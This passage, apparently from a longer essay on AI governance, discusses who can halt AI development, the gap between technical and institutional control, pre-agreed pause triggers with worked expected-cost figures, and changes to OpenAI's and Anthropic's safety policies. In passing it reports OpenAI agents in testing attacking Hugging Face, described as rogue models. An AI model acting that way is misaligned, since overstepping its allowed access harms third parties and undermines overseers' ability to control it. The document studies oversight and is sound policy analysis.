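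Narayanan and Kapoor give two historical examples. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. By contrast, a wave of terrorism after the invention of dynamite contributed to a lasting expansion of FBI surveillance. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that a licensing system for AI would also become a "permanent expansion of government powers". AI won't be the last technology with dangerous uses, so officials would always have a reason to extend the controls.

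Suppose there is a 20% chance that restraint becomes permanent, at a cost of 30 in lost benefits if the danger was never real. The expected cost of early restraint rises to

2 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 30 = 7.4

Waiting is now better if warnings come in time more than 27% of the time. This changes the threshold more than most rows in the table do. If a law expires unless legislators renew it, and this reduces the chance that it becomes permanent to 5%, the threshold rises again to 70%. The case for imposing a restriction early therefore depends as much on how easily people can end it as on the harm it does in the meantime.

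The tools for restraining AI development carry a similar risk. A government that can see where every chip is and what it is computing could use that information to stop a dangerous training run or to favour one company over its critics. Narayanan and Kapoor already cite the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk as a worrying example of state control. Barnett's regime would have rival states inspect each other, which gives some protection against governments cheating one another but not necessarily against a government abusing its power at home.

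### Someone who can say no

Even a government or company that has the means to stop a system may not use them. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical control from institutional control. An organisation has technical control if it can monitor, limit or stop the system, and institutional control if identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. For instance, OpenAI's responders could have ended the hacking test on June 27, but the leaders responsible for incidents didn't know what staff had already seen.

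Each condition can fail while the others hold. An engineer may know about a fault but have no power to act on it. An executive may have the power but also a bonus that depends on the release date. A supervisor may have power and independence but receive the report after the system has acted. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that if a system works faster than people can respond, the real decision is whether to let it run at all, and somebody has to make it beforehand.

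They would treat a power to stop as real only if someone has used or tested it. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and used many of them over several years, but never the strongest. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

OpenAI has part of such an arrangement. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, company leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), this committee can halt releases, and its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had delayed some. That is good evidence that somebody can block a release. But power over releases would not by itself have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents were still in testing.

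Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. According to Anthropic's record of policy changes, since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers. This gives the Trust better information and makes scrutiny of the company more independent, but a review doesn't stop development. Rosenbacke and colleagues found no leading laboratory that had said who outside the company could halt its work.

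One proposal is for all participating laboratories to pay into a shared fund that employs a supervisor inside each one. The supervisor could block actions on a short published list, such as starting a training run above a certain size or letting agents operate outside a test environment. Each important decision would also have a named owner and a written record of objections raised before the decision. Laboratories would start with the records, which a company can publish without slowing down or waiting for its rivals.

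The proposal has gaps, several of which the team acknowledges. Supervisors would depend on the laboratory for access and often for expertise. A laboratory could withdraw from the contract when a stop became expensive, so lasting supervision would need a law. People who fear blame may choose whichever decision is easiest to defend. Three of the four researchers also work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in the remedy.

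### Triggers agreed in advance

A company can save time by deciding in advance what evidence will make it stop. In the theft example, taking 30 days instead of 3 to cut the connection reduced the margin from 23 days to −4, and a trigger agreed beforehand could remove most of that delay. Stock exchanges use the same method when they suspend trading after prices fall by a set amount, so nobody has to choose the limit during a panic.

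It is hard to know whether the trigger for a pause has been reached. OpenAI, for example, committed to pausing development at the Critical level. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, after the attack on Hugging Face, several outside experts said the models appeared to have reached that level. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, thought the plain reading of the definition favoured a halt, but acknowledged that its reference to previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" left room for dispute. OpenAI didn't answer the question directly.

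Two weeks later, OpenAI used a more cautious test for a different model, Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. A trigger that applies unless the danger can be ruled out will lead to more false alarms, but it lets the company act before settling every doubt.

Anthropic's experience shows what can happen when a trigger becomes hard to act on. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's original policy committed it to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The policy did lead Anthropic to introduce stronger protections against weapons misuse in May 2025, and to take precautions when it was unsure whether a model had passed a threshold.

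In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy, explaining that the capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than expected (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds public goals and regular risk reports.

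Competition was another reason. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments are worth much. Anthropic kept the commitment while the burden was reasonable, and changed it before reaching levels it might have been unable to handle alone. A trigger for stopping is least reliable when the company can rewrite it and stopping would hurt the company most.

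Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that rules don't remove judgement. They move it to the people who define the trigger, measure the result and decide whether the conditions are met. Suppose a strict trigger catches real danger in time 80% of the time and stops work needlessly 5% of the time when there is no danger. A cautious one manages 95% but stops work needlessly 30% of the time. If a needless stop costs 5, the numbers from the earlier example give:

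strict trigger: 0.1 × (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 100) + 0.9 × 0.05 × 5 = 2.6

cautious trigger: 0.1 × (0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 100) + 0.9 × 0.3 × 5 = 2.3

The cautious trigger is better even though it causes six times as many needless stops. But if each needless stop counts as a loss of 10, the total loss is 2.9 with the strict trigger and 3.7 with the cautious one, so the strict trigger is better. A company can therefore justify pausing on weaker evidence if it makes pauses short and easy to end.

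No list of triggers will include every danger, so staff also need the authority to stop an agent on their own judgement if it does something that no rule mentions. Triggers and staff judgement can work together if reaching a trigger stops the work automatically and anyone who wants to resume it has to give written reasons. To keep a company from moving the threshold afterwards, an outside body would have to check the measurements and publish any changes.

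A company that stops alone may lose its lead to competitors without making the world safer. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that binding stops should take effect only once a set number of laboratories have signed up, the way many treaties do. OpenAI has said it will advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when and how development should slow or stop. Until such an agreement exists, Rosenbacke and colleagues want each laboratory to publish its own threshold, so that it would at least have to explain any breach in public.
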